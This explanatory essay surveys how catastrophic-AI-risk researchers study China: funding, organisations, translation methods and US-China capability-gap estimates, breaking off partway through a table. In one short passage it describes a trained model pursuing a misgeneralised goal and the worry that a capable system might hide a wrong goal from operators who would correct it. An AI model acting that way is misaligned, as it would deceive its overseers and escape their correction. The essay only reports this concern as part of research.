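# How Researchers of Catastrophic AI Risk Have Studied China

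## Why do researchers of catastrophic AI risk study China?

Researchers of catastrophic AI risk study China because they think that advanced AI could cause a global disaster, and that China will greatly influence whether it does. Their work on China, which took shape around 2018, is a small branch of AI governance, the field that studies and makes the rules, institutions and agreements that steer how people develop and use AI. They read Chinese policy documents, compare Chinese AI models with American ones, meet Chinese scientists and advise Western governments.

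Much of the early impetus came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members hold longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Tarsney and Thomas point out in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) that recent defences of longtermism all appeal to the enormous scale of the far future. That scale gives special weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

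A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that matches people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, so a forecast of AGI means little unless it gives one. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can correct or stop them.

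The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so English translators have to choose between them. A heading in the Chinese government's 2017 national plan for AI reads, in one translation, "Establish an AI safety supervision and evaluation system", which seems to be about testing whether software is safe. With "security" in place of "safety", the same heading seems to be about guarding state secrets. The "safety" version comes from *China's Plan to Lead in AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong, whose translator chose the word after noticing that an existing translation used "security" throughout the section. Either word can be defended, because under this heading the plan calls for research on national security and secrecy, and also for attention to jobs, social ethics and AI that stays "safe and controllable".

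Official usage is even broader. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, translated a Chinese standard for generative AI that lists more than 30 safety risks, from algorithmic bias to the way a chatbot answers questions about China's political system. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, warns Western researchers not to read their own concerns into such texts, since the standard lists violations of "core socialist values" first. A Chinese document about AI *anquan* may therefore cover loss of control, censorship, or both.

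A few Chinese bodies recur in this literature. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the 2017 plan. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet, and developers must file their models with it before a public launch. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (here, the industry ministry) oversees the technology sector. The Ministry of Science and Technology (the science ministry) has set up expert committees on AI governance. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, also writes AI safety standards and frameworks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry.

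### The argument, premise by premise

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, was early to argue for studying China. Todd and Tse (2018), in *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*, proposed "China specialist" as a priority career. The revised version, *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, still gives their rough target of at least ten people in effective altruism who have spent three years or more studying the relevant topics or living in China, with perhaps four of them working on AI. 80,000 Hours published a career review devoted to AI in 2022 and updated it in early 2026 as *China-related AI safety and governance*.

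Together, the two pages argue that advanced AI may be catastrophic, that China is one of the few states able to build it, that reducing the risk is a global public good which each state undersupplies, that coordination will not happen by itself, and that few people work on it. On this argument, an extra person should do a lot of good.

The reasons for studying China depend on the claim that advanced AI may be catastrophic, and estimates of that risk are uncertain. Shulman and Thornley collect several in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from AGI at 10% over the next century, based on a 50% chance of human-level AGI by 2120 and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Joseph Carlsmith puts the risk above 10% before 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5%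 chance of human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley regard these estimates as more speculative than those for nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and they acknowledge that answers to an earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in wording.

The mechanism is easier to assess than the percentages. Developers train an AI system by rewarding some outputs over others, and the system may pick up a goal that earned reward in training but differs from the one they intended. Researchers trained one model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right end of the stage. When they moved the coin, the model kept heading right. That failure did no harm, but Shulman and Thornley worry about a much more capable system that has a wrong goal and can work out that its operators would change the goal if they noticed.

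Philosophers disagree about how strong this reasoning is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that doubts about the leading arguments for existential risk from AI also cast doubt on longtermism, and make poverty, global health and climate change look like better uses of effort. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs a different objection, which holds that AI threatens humanity only through human frailty, and that because we already have reason to reduce that frailty, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of AI takeover. The last step is weak, and the paper itself treats it as open to debate. The objection applies less to work on China than to other work on AI risk, because governments that cut corners for fear of a rival are a fair example of human frailty.

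The least contested premise is that China is among the few states able to build advanced AI. In 2018 80,000 Hours ranked China third, after the United States and the United Kingdom, and included the United Kingdom only because the AI company DeepMind has its headquarters there. It passed over Russia because its technology industry was weaker and its economy smaller, and India because it thought India less likely to lead in new technologies and many English speakers there could already fill the gap in knowledge. In 2025 *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* described the United States and China as together responsible for the majority of global AI advancement. People still disagree about how far apart the two are, but the case for studying China does not require them to be level, because a state some way behind can still cut corners to catch up or stay out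 of an agreement that depends on its participation.

A public good, such as a stable climate, is one that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person's use does not diminish. If one country makes AI safer, everyone gains but only that country pays, so each has a reason to wait for the others. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) applied this reasoning to safety research, which "may be underfunded by default". Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) give the idea its fullest treatment in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, with co-authors from Oxford, Tsinghua University and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety and reports on it in English and Chinese. They add, however, that a great power may be what economists call a "privileged group", an actor with so much at stake that it provides the good alone, whatever others do.

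Shulman and Thornley's arithmetic suggests that the United States is in that position, at least for cheap measures. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost under $400 billion. If the package cut the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and the world population stayed below 9 billion, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 points. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the low end of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. The benefits to Americans alone would therefore exceed the cost, without relying on longtermism. The weak point is the 0.1-point reduction, which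 is Shulman and Thornley's judgement rather than a measurement, though on the same figures the package would still break even at about 0.06.

If that is right, free-riding cannot be the whole explanation for low spending, because the United States also spends less than its own interest would justify. Another cause, according to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), is that people who think extinction is likely discount the future more heavily and so invest less in preventing it. Formal models find that spending is too low, but their estimates of the right amount differ. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year even on very low estimates of the danger. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports an estimate by the economist Jones of at least 1% of GDP.

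China matters to this argument because some safety measures need several countries to take part. In Shulman and Thornley's example, a measure that cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1-point reduction would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worth funding for a group of countries that split the bill. One country can also pay for safety research that everyone can use. But if it slows its own AI development, the world gains much less if a rival carries on. The country also gives up some local progress, which 80,000 Hours names as one of the drawbacks of safety. The public-good argument for studying China is therefore strong where safety requires restraint, and weaker where it requires only money.

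80,000 Hours gives two reasons to doubt that coordination between the United States and China will happen by itself. The first is power transition theory, which predicts conflict when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with a dominant state, though 80,000 Hours notes that scholars dispute both the theory and its application to this case. The second is that the two countries differ in ideology and type of government. They have still found some common ground without much help from specialists. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that some safety advances give so little competitive edge that rivals can share them, as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. On the Chinese side, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls cooperation "the most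 rational choice" even amid strategic competition. None of this shows that either government would make real sacrifices for safety, which is the kind of coordination the argument is about. 80,000 Hours remains "highly uncertain" whether more effort would help.

The claim that few people work on the problem is the most out of date. 80,000 Hours guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance, and that under 10% of them, or fewer than 100, were trying to improve coordination between China and the West. It based the percentage on an October 2021 count at two organisations, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Partnership on AI, where three of 60 staff and affiliates worked on China. That is a small sample for a worldwide estimate. 80,000 Hours kept the number in its 2026 update, but the field has grown since 2021, so the estimate is better read as a description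 of that year.

### What 80,000 Hours holds against its own advice

In its career review, 80,000 Hours says that a person on this path will have much impact only if four conditions hold. The person must be able to influence key decisions when they arise, and must have the judgement to push them the right way. AI must also turn out to have large downsides or upsides, and the coordination problem must be solvable but not about to be solved anyway. 80,000 Hours thinks it somewhat unlikely that all four conditions will hold, and concludes that the median person on this path will have little impact. It still considers the expected impact, meaning the average over all the ways things could go, to be high, because impact could be very large if the conditions do hold. It adds that expertise on China is useful elsewhere if the plan fails.

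That reply answers the complaint that most people will achieve nothing, but it works less well against the possibility of doing harm, because the average can be high even if some people do great harm. 80,000 Hours worries most about people who act alone, since one person's mistake can harm a whole field. It gives the example of a safety researcher at a leading Chinese AI company, who might spread good practice or "might simply accelerate the technology" and make the race worse.

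A 2018 article advised enthusiasts against going to China to try to start a movement, because first impressions are hard to undo and the authorities are wary of independent groups that seek change from below. Translation was another risk, since one Chinese rendering of "existential risk" (生存危机) differs by a single character from the name of a computer game (生化危机). The article recommended building a small number of strong connections with Chinese experts instead of running a public campaign.

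The risk that cooperation will assist abuses is harder to plan around. 80,000 Hours asks what harmful uses of AI might follow from a compromise that a specialist helped to broker. Colville's reading of the Chinese standard gives some grounds for this concern, because methods for controlling what a model says can be used for censorship as well as safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) divides the risk into advances in dangerous capabilities, leaks of sensitive information and openings for hostile acts, and finds that it varies considerably by subject. It judges research on shared protocols and on ways to verify what the other side is doing to be suitable for cooperation. Choosing suitable subjects answers part of the objection, but it doesn't help someone who works on broad diplomacy, where nobody can fix the subject in advance.

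Personal risks also weaken the promise of good backup career options. Spending time in China or having close contact with Chinese nationals can make it harder to get an American security clearance. Studying abroad can rule out some Chinese public-sector jobs. In 2021 Beijing sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, which 80,000 Hours describes as Europe's leading think tank on the country.

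### Forecasting, preventing a race and finding partners

Researchers who accept the argument may want different things from studying China. Some want to forecast who will build advanced AI, when, and with what aims. Jeffrey Ding's report on China's AI ambitions, discussed in the 80,000 Hours interview *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong*, is an example. A forecast needs to be accurate but doesn't commit its author to any policy, so it can be used both by officials who want to outpace China and by those who want an agreement with it.

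Others want to prevent a race. They worry about race dynamics, the pressure on rivals to spend less on safety in order to finish first, so they care about what each side believes about the other as well as what is true. This can put them at odds with the forecasters, since an accurate report that China is catching up may persuade Americans to hurry. 80,000 Hours sees a related tension between national security think tanks, which may face pressure to serve policymakers who want a strategic advantage, and research groups with a longer horizon, which have more freedom to look for disinterested ways to coordinate. Rivalry may not always lead to a race, however. 80,000 Hours observes in a footnote that many industries reward the first to market without a collapse in safety, thanks to regulation, legal liability and market forces.

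A third group of researchers is looking for Chinese scientists, companies and officials who take the same dangers seriously and could become partners. Brian Tse, co-author of the 2018 article, made the case for seeking such partners in a talk on cooperation between China and the West. Nathan Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, describes a meeting in Venice that brought the Western AI pioneers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio together with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang from China. To identify partners, researchers have to judge how sincere and influential they are, which benchmark scores do not measure. The China AI Safety and Development Association, for example, presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) began its study of the association with basic questions, such as what it was and how it had come about.

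The same finding can be good news for researchers with one purpose and bad news for those with another. If Chinese developers caught up with American ones, forecasters would revise their estimates, and researchers worried about a race would have more reason to worry. Those looking for Chinese partners might benefit, because Chinese safety researchers would have more capable systems of their own to study.

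## Who has done this research, with what money and by what methods?

The first sizeable programme developed at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues studied threats to humanity's long-term future. By 2018 its researchers on the politics of AI had formed the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, with the political scientist Allan Dafoe as director. In *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, Dafoe counted five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he described the group as "almost a dozen of us".

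Much of the money came from people who shared the group's worries. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that mainly spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now calls itself Coefficient Giving, had just awarded the institute £13.3 million. That grant was for the whole institute, so the share that went to work on China must have been small. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave $276,000. GovAI has longtermist origins as well as longtermist funders. The institute closed in 2024, but GovAI continues as an independent organisation.

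Dafoe also wrote the new field's list of questions, *AI Governance* (2018), for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists "who prioritize addressing extreme stakes", many of them effective altruists. He concentrated on extreme risks without claiming that they were probable. One of his questions about China was how much it gains, compared with rich and mostly democratic countries, from its ability to steer a large economy, collect and share citizens' data and shut out foreign competitors. He then asked what the United States could do to reinforce its lead, and a later part of the agenda deals with ways to avoid or end a race. People who now disagree about China policy can therefore trace their research to the same document.

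Jeffrey Ding, then a doctoral student who had worked at the US State Department and Hong Kong's Legislative Council, did most of GovAI's work on China. His 2018 GovAI report, *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, compared China's AI strategy with its earlier science plans and built an index of national AI potential. He also started ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese writing on AI. Ding is now an assistant professor at George Washington University, and ChinAI is free to read and funded by voluntary payments from readers. The newsletter began inside a longtermist programme but also covers subjects unrelated to catastrophe; one recent issue recommends an article on how Chinese robot vacuum cleaners overtook an American brand.

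Washington got a much bigger programme in January 2019, when Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start CSET. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains the grant. The foundation thought national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, which does nothing to reduce accidents, and it wanted them to hear from people who took accidents and arms races seriously. But it worried that useful advice might not be possible yet, and that a think tank that drew attention to AI might bring on regulation too early. The foundation said it would need to reconsider its support if CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, left.

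Matheny had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and Open Philanthropy believed he shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing good. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and then lived in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate. Other founding staff had no such ties. William Hannas, the lead analyst, had been the main specialist on Chinese science and technology at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which collects and translates public material. CSET's connection to longtermism is mostly its funding, since its audience and many of its staff come from national security.

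The foundation gave a further $8 million in January 2021. Matheny left for the White House that March, but in August the foundation gave another $38.92 million, bringing its three grants to $101.92 million. CSET put the last increase at $42 million. By then it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. In *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, Matheny's successor, Dewey Murdick, told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant "was basically a risk" and the new one a validation. CSET (2026) names Craig Falls and Google.org as its only donors of $1 million or more in 2025, and does not name Open Philanthropy at all. That may only mean that the foundation had paid in earlier years, since its funding agreement ran to 2025. Toner became interim executive director in 2025.

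Concordia AI is the main programme inside China. Its founder, Brian Tse, co-wrote the 2018 80,000 Hours guide, so its roots are close to longtermism, though it works in a very different setting. According to GovAI's *Brian Tse*, Concordia AI is a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore, and Tse is a policy affiliate of GovAI, an adviser to China's World AI Conference and an expert member of the safety committee of China's AI Industry Alliance. His colleague Kwan Yee Ng worked with the Peking University scholar Wang Jisi before joining Concordia AI, according to AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*. She manages its part in Track II dialogues (talks between unofficial experts of two countries) and has been a writer for the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. Concordia AI also surveys Chinese safety research and publishes a newsletter, AI Safety in China.

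Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Singer also co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab. Carnegie is more than a century old and predates longtermism, but 80,000 Hours lists it among Coefficient Giving's grantees for work on Chinese views of biosecurity. RAND is also an older institution. It began as a research project for the US Air Force, and Open Philanthropy gave it $2.5 million in 2025 for work on emerging technology. Among the younger organizations, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) grew out of an effective altruist research group, and the MATS fellowship, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, has received at least $709,567 from Open Philanthropy. China is only one of several subjects studied at RAND, IAPS and MATS.

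### How many people work on it

In 2018, 80,000 Hours thought it would be useful for as many as 10 to 20 effective altruists to become experts on China within a few years. To reach that number, it wanted at least 30 people to try the path seriously and a network of over 100 people within two years. It based its career suggestions on several weeks of research by one expert, which it called "very preliminary". It knew of no Chinese organisation that worked explicitly on long-term AI safety.

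The same guide advised against outreach in China partly because of experience at home. In its early days 80,000 Hours had promoted "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and after years of corrections people still thought this was its main advice. It feared a worse outcome in China, where the authorities might blacklist an organisation.

The later guess of under 100 people dates from 2021, and no newer count seems to have replaced it. 80,000 Hours included only people who actively try to improve coordination between China and the West, which would exclude a CSET analyst who studies the Chinese army's purchases. CSET alone had more than 50 staff that year, working on all subjects. A new count of everyone who studies Chinese AI for any purpose would probably be higher.

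### How researchers work from Chinese sources

The research starts with translation because, as Ding has pointed out, Chinese media quickly translate Western news about AI, while little Chinese writing on AI appears in English. ChinAI, CSET and Stanford's DigiChina project all try to fill the gap. CSET has the largest operation, with an in-house team and a public glossary. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which hosts CSET's data tools, puts the glossary at more than 15,000 terms, from scientific vocabulary to political slogans and the names of agencies. The translation manager, Ben Murphy, alone decides every entry. According to CSET's *Ben Murphy*, he spent 14 years at the CIA as a linguist, analyst and editor, among other roles. Having one person decide keeps translations consistent, so a reader can follow a term through hundreds of documents, but a poor choice will appear in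 all of them. Because the glossary is public, outsiders can at least see the choice and dispute it.

Researchers next work out how much authority a text has. Chinese institutions publish a great deal about AI, and a scholar's proposal can look much like a government document in English translation.

| Kind of text | Example | What a researcher can infer |
|---|---|---|
| State Council plan | The AI plan of 2017 | A national priority, perhaps one that companies and cities already had |
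| Binding regulation | The generative AI rules of 2023 | Legal duties, such as security assessments and the filing of algorithms |
| Technical standard | The generative AI standard with more than 30 risks | What regulators expect developers to test for |
| Statement of principles | The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 | Ideas that institutions will endorse in public |
| Think tank report | CAICT's safety report of 2025 | What specialists close to a ministry are reading and worrying about |
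| Scholars' draft law | The expert drafts of an AI law that Concordia AI covered in 2026 | Options that lawyers would like the state to consider |

Rank is only a rough guide to importance. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Ding said the 2017 plan reflected existing momentum, since Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba had already turned to AI and cities such as Shenzhen had set up their own funds. A researcher who credits the plan with everything that followed will overrate Beijing's control. Ding also thought the 2019 principles had no "teeth" unless someone enforced them or paid for research, and he thought the same of ethical statements from Google and Microsoft.

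An author's employer is an equally rough guide. Nearly all Chinese universities and think tanks have ties to the government, so researchers learn little from knowing that a tie exists. They learn more by asking whether an institution has a direct route to decision-makers. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, whose members are mostly retired officials.

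Researchers who follow standards compare the draft that a committee such as TC260 publishes for comment with the later final version. The differences show what companies or ministries objected to, or at least what the committee reconsidered. Researchers can also learn from earlier documents, such as a white paper on AI standards that Ding translated in 2018. The government bodies and companies that wrote it wanted the design goals of AI to agree with the interests and morals of most humans. This is close to what Western researchers call alignment, but a white paper isn't binding, so researchers need to check whether the idea later appears in a standard that developers have to meet.

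Someone who read only the 2024 version of CAICT's safety benchmark, a set of tests for AI models, would have a much too generous picture of what CAICT was measuring. That version, from April, covered an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", which sound like the concerns of Western researchers who fear loss of control. When Ding checked again, the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Of three Chinese safety benchmarks he had followed, this was the only one with regular updates.

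Interviews can reveal what documents leave out. Many Chinese AI companies have publicly committed to responsible development, but 80,000 Hours advises anyone considering a job at one to talk to its staff, because attitudes inside may not match the commitments. However, people choose whether to be interviewed, and Chinese scientists who meet foreign safety researchers are probably more worried about safety than colleagues who don't. Officials also have reasons to be careful with foreigners. Some researchers can't travel to China to conduct interviews because of the sanctions Beijing placed on European and British scholars and institutions in 2021.

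Counting depends less than any other method on what people claim to believe. A researcher who counts scientific papers gathers them from a database, then assigns each to a country by its authors' institutions and to a subject by its keywords or citations. Each step requires choices, such as whether a paper by one author in Beijing and another in Boston counts for China, for the United States, for both, or as half for each. The researcher also has to decide whether to give all papers equal weight, since a country can produce many papers that nobody uses.

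CSET has applied the method to military purchases. Its analysts collected thousands of procurement documents from the People's Liberation Army. A study they published in September 2025 examined which companies were winning nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts, and another in 2026 examined what the army wanted to buy. Contracts are better evidence than speeches because the buyer has committed money. But the analysts can only count what the army publishes, so secret purchases are missing. A contract also does not prove that an AI system works or that soldiers use it.

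### From a Chinese report to an English claim

Issue 343 of ChinAI, which covers CAICT's 2025 report on the governance of AI *anquan*, lets readers follow one text's translation into English and see how many chances there are for error, even with a careful translator.

The first is the choice of text. Ding lets his subscribers vote on what he translates, and they overwhelmingly picked the CAICT report. He had hoped for an article titled "The People who Resist AI". His readers' preference for official white papers is reasonable, but it means English speakers learn more about what Chinese institutions publish on safety than about Chinese people who object to AI.

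Ding identifies the four authors' affiliations as CAICT, the China AI Industry Alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. These affiliations make the report a good sign of what people near the regulators know, but not a statement of policy by either ministry. The newsletter gives the industry ministry's name as "Information and Industry Technology" instead of "Industry and Information Technology", which may make the ministry harder to search for.

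The translation involves judgement. Ding translates *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", as "safety/security" throughout, which is accurate but leaves the reader to work out which one a passage is about. CAICT lists 价值对齐失效 among the "unknown risks" of more capable models, and Ding translates this as "value alignment lapses". The last two characters can also mean "failure". "Lapses" suggests something minor and temporary, whereas "alignment failure" would sound to an English-speaking safety researcher like the central problem of the field. Neither translation is wrong, so a writer could play the risk up or down by choosing between them.

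Some mistakes were already in the Chinese text. CAICT describes a game of Chinese chess in which the Chinese model DeepSeek tricked ChatGPT into accepting false rules. Ding thinks the game was ordinary chess, and points to a video of it. CAICT also warns that criminals can set up KawaiiGPT, a chatbot for hackers, in under five minutes. Ding cites another analysis that found such tools technically underwhelming. A translation without these comments would have made both claims look more reliable than they are.

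Most English readers will see only part of the report. The newsletter issue covers its key takeaways, in slide form, and translates the first half. Notes on the second half are to follow a week later, and Ding asks for volunteers to help with the full text. This is normal for a newsletter that one person writes alongside a university job, but an argument in the untranslated pages might change the meaning of a phrase in the translated ones.

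The last step is the English claim, which can go further than the text. In a comment below the issue, one reader praises the report's "emphasis" on value alignment lapses and promotes a product that supposedly fixes them. Ding had mentioned the phrase, which came from a slide, as one interesting item, and the only results he had found in the report from CAICT's safety benchmark were about hallucination. A hurried policy writer could go further still and write that the Chinese government fears losing control of AI. The text supports only the claim that specialists at a ministry's think tank and three other bodies count failures of value alignment among the unknown risks of advanced models.

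### Where the evidence is weakest

Official English versions don't reliably avoid these problems. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2022) found that translations from China's foreign ministry vary in quality and sometimes convey a different message from the original, perhaps on purpose. The ministry often works from edited paraphrases of what a leader said, and its Chinese and English texts are for different readers. A researcher who quotes only the English version may be quoting what Beijing wants foreigners to hear. Translations into Chinese can also mislead. The first Chinese rendering of "effective altruism" (有效利他主义) implied a great deal of self-sacrifice and sounded like a foreign political ideology. 80,000 Hours discovered this after people had begun to use the term.

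Access to sources is getting worse. In 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, suspended foreign institutions' access to some of its collections, including theses and conference papers. Researchers abroad now rely more on what Chinese organizations publish openly online, and those organizations know that foreigners read it. The loss is hard to measure because researchers without access can't tell how the missing material would have changed their conclusions.

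Selective use of evidence is a bigger problem than mistranslation, in part because each quotation can be accurate. Ding warned in 2019 that Americans would use China as a bogeyman whether or not its AI was as strong as the headlines claimed. His example was a leaked memo from the US National Security Council that justified a plan for 5G mobile networks partly by claiming that China was ahead in AI, without explaining the connection. People who hope for cooperation are also selective. 80,000 Hours lists Chinese regulations, a safety framework and a meeting of scientists as signs of growing interest in safety, and concludes that the problem is somewhat tractable "compared to a hypothetical scenario" in which Chinese actors do not care. That is a weak comparison, and the list would look less impressive beside a count of everything Chinese bodies published on AI in those years.

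Concordia AI is hard to replace as a source because it reads the Chinese literature closely and knows many of the people who write it. It also has a position of its own. In an opinion piece for *Time*, *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse attacks the idea that China's supposed indifference to safety excuses American haste. He also sits on the safety committee of the AI Industry Alliance, whose members help to write reports like CAICT's. The seat gives him access to them but would make it awkward for him to criticise them harshly. This doesn't make Concordia AI's facts wrong, and its newsletter usually points to documents that others can check. But its judgement of how serious Chinese institutions are about safety needs support from someone who has less to lose by concluding that they aren't.

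CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Google.org and the Musk Foundation among its donors of $1 million to $10 million, Microsoft and Apple at lower amounts, and the chipmaker Nvidia at under $15,000. Some of these companies gain or lose from American policy on China, which CSET's work informs. CSET says that its agenda comes from policymakers' questions and its own analysts, that it does not lobby, and that staff must disclose outside interests. The corporate gifts are also small beside Open Philanthropy's. Policymakers probably influence CSET more than its donors do, because a think tank that answers officials' questions will spend much of its time on the subjects they favor. Open Philanthropy funded CSET because it feared a single-minded pursuit of technological superiority, yet in April 2025 CSET held a symposium on *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*.

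The early programmes were also not fully independent of one another. The people Dafoe thanked for help with his research agenda include Toner, Tse and Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy. Such overlap is unsurprising in a small field and probably helped people learn quickly. But it made agreement about China between GovAI, CSET and Open Philanthropy in those years weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would have been.

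The people best able to correct mistakes about China may find it hardest to be heard in Washington. Ties to China can complicate security clearances, and 80,000 Hours has heard that even a visit might rule someone out of some Western government jobs. The effect varies. Matthew Pottinger spent seven years as a reporter in Beijing and later became deputy national security adviser, and the US government's own Boren Awards pay students to go to China. Only a small fraction of jobs at the relevant think tanks need a clearance. But the law firm Nixon Peabody noticed that investigations of researchers with ties to China increased sharply in early 2025, and 80,000 Hours now advises Chinese nationals to weigh the political situation before becoming China analysts at an American think tank.

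## How far is Chinese AI behind American AI?

Most estimates from 2026 put China's best AI models between four and nine months behind America's best. Researchers can estimate this gap by giving both countries' models the same tests. When Jeffrey Ding wrote his 2018 report, there were no general-purpose models worth comparing this way, so he measured the resources a country needs to build AI.

### The AI Potential Index

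In that GovAI report, Ding named four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. For each driver, he found one to three measures with reliable figures for both countries and expressed them as shares of the world total. He averaged the measures within each driver, then averaged the four drivers with equal weight. The resulting AI Potential Index runs from 0 to 100, where 100 would mean that one country controlled all AI technology.

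| Driver | Measures (China's share, then the American share) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production (4%, 50%); funding for makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip (7.6%, 42.4%) | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users (20%, 5.5%) | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts (13.1%, 26.2%); presentations at a leading AI conference (20.5%, 48.4%) | 16.8 | 37.3 |
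| Commercial sector | AI companies (23%, 42%); investment in 2012–2016 (6.6%, 43.4%); funding for start-ups in 2017 (48%, 38%) | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four drivers | 17 | 33 |

Ding concluded that China had about half the AI capability of the United States and led only in data. Some people, including Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought that data would outweigh everything else. Ding used the index to work out how important data would have to be for Lu to be right. If data counts *w* times as much as each of the other drivers, the two countries are level when 20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6, which makes *w* about 5.2. Ding gave the figure as "over four times", which is true but a little low.

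He called the index a first cut and thought the relative sizes mattered more than the exact numbers. Some of the inputs were unstable. China's share of the world's funding for AI start-ups was 11.3% in 2016 and 48% in 2017, and with the earlier figure its overall score would have been 14. The number of mobile phone users is also a poor proxy for the data that language models learn from, much of which is text from the public internet. Weighting the drivers equally obscures an American lead of eight to one in hardware, the driver that governments have fought over most since then. Because the index measures resources, nobody can convert its scores into the number of months between the two countries.

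### Ding's case that invention matters less than adoption

In June 2019 Ding told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that China had been "hyped as an AI superpower" about to overtake the United States, according to Air Force Times (2019). CSET, whose Helen Toner testified at the same hearing, summarised his view as being that the United States had an advantage in foundational AI, while China was comparatively successful in business applications. A year later he repeated his warning about the hype to Klotz in *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?* China had won some 900 patents related to facial recognition in 2017, against fewer than 150 for the United States, but Ding thought such counts gave too simple a picture.

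He also told Klotz that AI is a general purpose technology, one with uses in many fields, and that many of its benefits will be economic. His later work builds on this. His dissertation studied how past technological revolutions influenced the rise and fall of great powers, according to NCUSCR, a committee that promotes US-China relations. A general purpose technology makes a country richer only as ordinary firms learn to use it, so a country that invents less but adopts more widely can end up ahead.

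Ding applied the argument to China in testimony to the Senate intelligence committee in 2023. The South China Morning Post quoted him as saying that China's adoption rates for cloud computing and industrial software "lag far behind the US". This is indirect evidence, since he was inferring how AI would spread from the spread of similar technologies. Chinese AI has since gained many users. *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao passed 50 million daily users during the 2026 Lunar New Year holiday. But chatbot use during a holiday promotion is weak evidence that factories are reorganising their work around AI, so Ding may still be right.

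His argument is about national power. It is less helpful to someone worried about catastrophe, because a company could lose control of a very capable system that hardly anyone had adopted. Someone assessing that risk mainly needs to know how close Chinese developers are to the frontier.

### Measuring the gap in months

A capability lag is the time between one country's best model reaching a level of capability and another country's best model matching it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has estimated the lag between China and the United States. In May 2026 it published a separate estimate for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests individual Chinese models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which the center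 published in July, covers a model from a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu.

| Source | What it compared | Period or model release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | January 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
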